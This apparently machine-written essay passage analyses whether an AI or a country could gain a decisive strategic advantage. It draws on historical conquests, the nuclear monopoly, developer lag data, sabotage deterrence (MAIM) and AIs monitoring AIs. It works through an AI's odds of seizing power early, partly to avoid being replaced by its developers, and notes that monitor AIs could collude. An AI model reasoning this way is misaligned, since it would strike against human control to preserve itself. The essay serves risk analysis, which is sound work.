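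One participant in the reading group called these conquests two examples of a decisive strategic advantage, in which a few hundred men with better technology defeated millions without reinforcements. But Cortés did gain reinforcements in 1520, when he won over most of a larger Spanish force that the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest him. Soon afterwards the Aztecs drove him out of Tenochtitlán and killed hundreds of his men, so his weapons alone were not decisive. When he returned, tens of thousands of Indigenous allies fought on his side. According to Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, smallpox had also killed thousands of people in the city and badly weakened its army.

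Cortés's reliance on local allies weakens the comparison less than it might seem. Kokotajlo replied in the reading group that an AI would have human allies too. It might advise one side in a world war and turn out to be in charge when the war ended. Spain likewise later asserted its authority over Cortés's allies.

Disease is harder to set aside, because it killed the Spaniards' opponents without the Spaniards planning it. An AI would be immune to human diseases, but it would have to make and spread one deliberately. Disease was not necessary everywhere, though. In the same period, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque captured several important ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, but he did not conquer the large states inland.

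We also remember Cortés and Pizarro because they won. Pánfilo de Narváez, who commanded the force sent to arrest Cortés, led about three hundred men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. The conquests show that a small group can win without outproducing its opponents, which counts against treating Christiano's 10,000-fold increase as a requirement, but they don't show that better technology makes victory likely. The Aztecs also knew almost nothing about Spain when Cortés arrived, while people have been discussing AI takeovers for decades.

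### The American nuclear monopoly

Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage or been able to get one. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both advocated threatening or launching a first strike on the Soviet Union.

The American nuclear advantage may have been smaller than it looked. The United States had only nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in 1948. One member of the reading group pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its army, territory and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Losing a few more cities might not have defeated it, and Stalin might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. Grace added that even if the United States as a whole could have dominated the world, a small group within it would have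 found this much harder.

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly through the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin rejected the plan because other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union at the United Nations. Three years later the Soviet Union tested a bomb closely based on an American design that spies had passed on.

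This is good evidence that a country can lead in a decisive-looking technology for four years without ruling the world, and that espionage can shorten a lead. But the United States held back partly because of the suffering another war would cause and moral objections to starting one, which might not deter an AI. Atomic bombs also didn't help American scientists invent better bombs, whereas a more capable AI can help build the next one. A four-year lead in AI could therefore grow in a way that the nuclear lead did not.

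### Catastrophe without domination

A system could do enormous harm without being able to rule anyone. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, the AI risk researcher Kaj Sotala calls this lesser degree of power a major strategic advantage, defined as enough of an advantage to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. A catastrophe, in this definition, seriously damages human well-being worldwide and kills at least ten million people.

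Causing such a catastrophe takes less capability than dominating the world, because an attacker needs to succeed only once, even if it is later defeated. An AI might kill ten million people with a single weapon that got past one set of defences, without having to overcome every important opponent and prevent new ones from appearing. Sotala notes that a person of ordinary intelligence could start a world war if they controlled a nuclear power's arsenal. An AI might likewise need exceptional ability in only one area, such as biological weapons, hacking or manipulation. The ability it needed would depend on how well people had prepared their defences.

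Competition could also make an AI strike before it was ready. Suppose it has a 10% chance of taking over today and would have a 60% chance after another year of preparation. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that within the year a rival will act first or its developers will replace it, waiting leaves it with a 6% chance. It does better to act now, although it will probably fail. Several AIs in this position might make a series of failed attempts that killed millions of people. The resulting disorder could make it harder for governments to stop the next attempt.

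AIs may also gain power without any attack, as companies delegate more and more work to them. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes both this gradual shift and a sudden jump in ability as routes to a decisive advantage. The gradual shift would not require any single system to be far ahead of the others.

### How close the leading developers are

By late 2026 there were several ways to measure the gap between developers. The best data concern *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days these models took to match scores that closed models had reached. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average gap based on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities and a separate estimate based on the length of tasks that models can complete. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months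 behind on cyber* (Barry) uses another Epoch index to compare open-weight and closed models on hacking.

| What the source compares | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo | 177 days | Raschka |
| Average on Epoch's general index | About 4 months | Mozilla |
| Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
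| GLM-5.3 on hacking | 6–7 months | Barry |

These lags are much shorter than the four years between the American and Soviet atomic bombs. Mozilla calculates that with a lag of 4.4 months, closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. For the same lag to produce a thousandfold gap, the length of tasks closed models can handle would have to double about every 13 days, but it was doubling every 5.5 months. For open models, it was doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, though leading companies might speed up as AI does more of their research.

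Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models, but they may find it harder to stay close to the leading models. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that their lag could grow to nine months because of export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

The leading American companies are closer to one another, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was clearly ahead in everything. Claude Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra on freelance projects, but OpenAI's models were the first to break into the AI Security Institute's hardest test network.

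Public comparisons leave out the stronger models that companies have not released. If a laboratory uses a model privately for three months before its release, outsiders are three months further behind than the release dates suggest. A company could therefore hide a growing lead. If it stopped releasing its best models, it would also keep its rivals from training on those models' outputs.

A lead of a few months may not be enough for domination. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that a country with the most advanced AI might dominate rivals that had only today's AI, but not rivals one generation behind. It also argues that rivals could close the gap by stealing the leader's model. On a common five-level scale of computer security, people generally put AI companies at level two or three, and only level five would keep out the most capable governments. A thief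 would still need enough chips and skilled staff to run and improve the model.

### Whether the first superintelligence would dominate

Strategists disagree about what such leads will mean once AI can do its own research. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues describe three groups in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*. The first expects whoever builds superintelligence first to dominate everyone else. The second expects humanity to lose control of it, and probably to go extinct or be permanently disempowered. The third expects AI to replace much human work without letting one power defeat all the others.

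*The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, takes the first position, that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". The usual reasoning is that once AI does its own research, even a small lead will keep growing, and that the leader can then develop weapons that destroy its opponents' defences with little loss to itself. The table of the two projects three months apart supports the claim that the lead will keep growing only if the follower can't copy the leader and growth doesn't level off too soon.

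Nuclear weapons are an obstacle to the second step. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes an advantage that leaves an opponent's nuclear deterrent intact from a "strategic monopoly", which would remove it. An AI that could shut down another country's infrastructure would provide the first kind of advantage. A monopoly would require something like finding every missile submarine or stopping every missile, since even a few surviving warheads could destroy several cities. If an opponent launched 200 warheads and a defence had an independent 99% chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping them all would be about 13%.

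According to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts even if a superintelligence made them. Rendall and his co-authors are less sure, and compare people who speculate about this to gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. This comparison is a good reason not to rule out a method nobody has imagined, but it doesn't show that one exists.

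For a country to dominate, its leaders must also keep control of their own AI. People who expect humanity to lose control often agree that superintelligence would be overwhelmingly powerful, but they expect the AI to hold that power rather than the government that built it. Even if the AI stayed obedient, a small group with access to it might be able to overthrow that government.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) builds these disagreements into a mathematical model of two competing countries. The variable W runs from 0, where the winner gains no advantage, to 1, where the winner takes everything. C is the harm from losing control of the AI, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Both countries suffer that harm, whichever of them built the AI. If a country were sure to win the race but had a 20% chance of losing control, racing would be worth 0.8 − 0.2C. That is worse than getting nothing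 if C is above 4, which is easy to believe if losing control could mean extinction. So even a country that expected the winner to take everything could have a selfish reason to accept a moratorium.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would not wait for one country to dominate them. If one country seemed close to a strategic monopoly, others would sabotage its AI project before it could finish. Knowing this, no country would try. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking because each expects to be destroyed in return. They describe five steps of escalation:

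1. Spies learn what the rival project is doing.
2. Hackers or bribed insiders secretly damage its training runs.
3. Open cyberattacks disable its data centres or their power supply.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy those buildings.
5. The attacker threatens or strikes targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They think a country could not easily protect itself. Building a data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building one on the surface, and spies or hackers could still get in.

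Countries have sabotaged dangerous projects before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives the examples of Allied attacks on Germany's nuclear programme and later cyberattacks on those of Iran and North Korea. These cases only partly support MAIM, because North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, and none of the three targets could retaliate with a nuclear strike when the attacks on its programme began. The United States also considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but did not do it.

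The United States and China now both have nuclear weapons, which makes an attack on either one's data centres much more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would start a war over research that looked harmless, and they think it unclear whether cyberattacks alone would be enough. But they think a government might take the risk if it could see that its rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion, much as the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba.

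The government might not notice the leading project's progress in time. In Bostrom's example, that progress looks unremarkable until the last few weeks, and the decisive work could happen on computers that also serve ordinary customers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* therefore says that stable deterrence would require each side to have good information about the other's projects as well as the means to sabotage them. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest inspections, including some by AI systems that could check a project without revealing its secrets.

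Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better algorithms and chips would gradually make huge data centres less necessary, so rivals would have fewer obvious targets. AI might also make computer defences so good that only missile attacks would work. MAIM could then slow a race for some years but would become more dangerous over time. An AI that was already ahead could use the same methods to hold back its rivals, as Bostrom suggests a leader might.

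### Whether balancing AIs would protect people

If no system gets far ahead, many AIs might restrain one another. In a 2007 talk, transcribed by a member of the reading group, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro proposed a society of humans and AIs under a shared constitution. He said humans would probably be too slow to supervise the AIs, but "AIs could monitor AIs", since each would have an interest in stopping any other that broke the law.

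Using several AIs as monitors could work well if they fail in different ways. If each of five monitors misses a dangerous plan 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it only about 0.03% of the time. If they are copies of one model, or learned the same blind spot from similar training, all five may miss it nearly 20% of the time. The monitors also have to report what they find. As Karnofsky argued, rival AIs won't restrain one another if their goals lead them to join forces.

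A balance among powerful agents doesn't necessarily protect weaker ones. The European powers restrained one another for much of the nineteenth century. In 1884 and 1885 they met in Berlin to agree on rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no African government took part. AIs could also choose a settlement over a damaging conflict, and divide up resources that people need. If they could enforce the agreement, it would count as a singleton by Bostrom's definition, even though no single AI had won.

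People would be safer if some of the AIs reliably acted on their behalf, or if the AIs still depended on them for electricity, chips and repairs. Competition could weaken both protections. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how an army that kept humans in charge of every decision might lose to one that let AI decide, so each side would have a reason to give AI more authority. Companies would face similar pressure. People could gradually lose the ability to run their own defences and industries even if no system ever gained a decisive strategic advantage.
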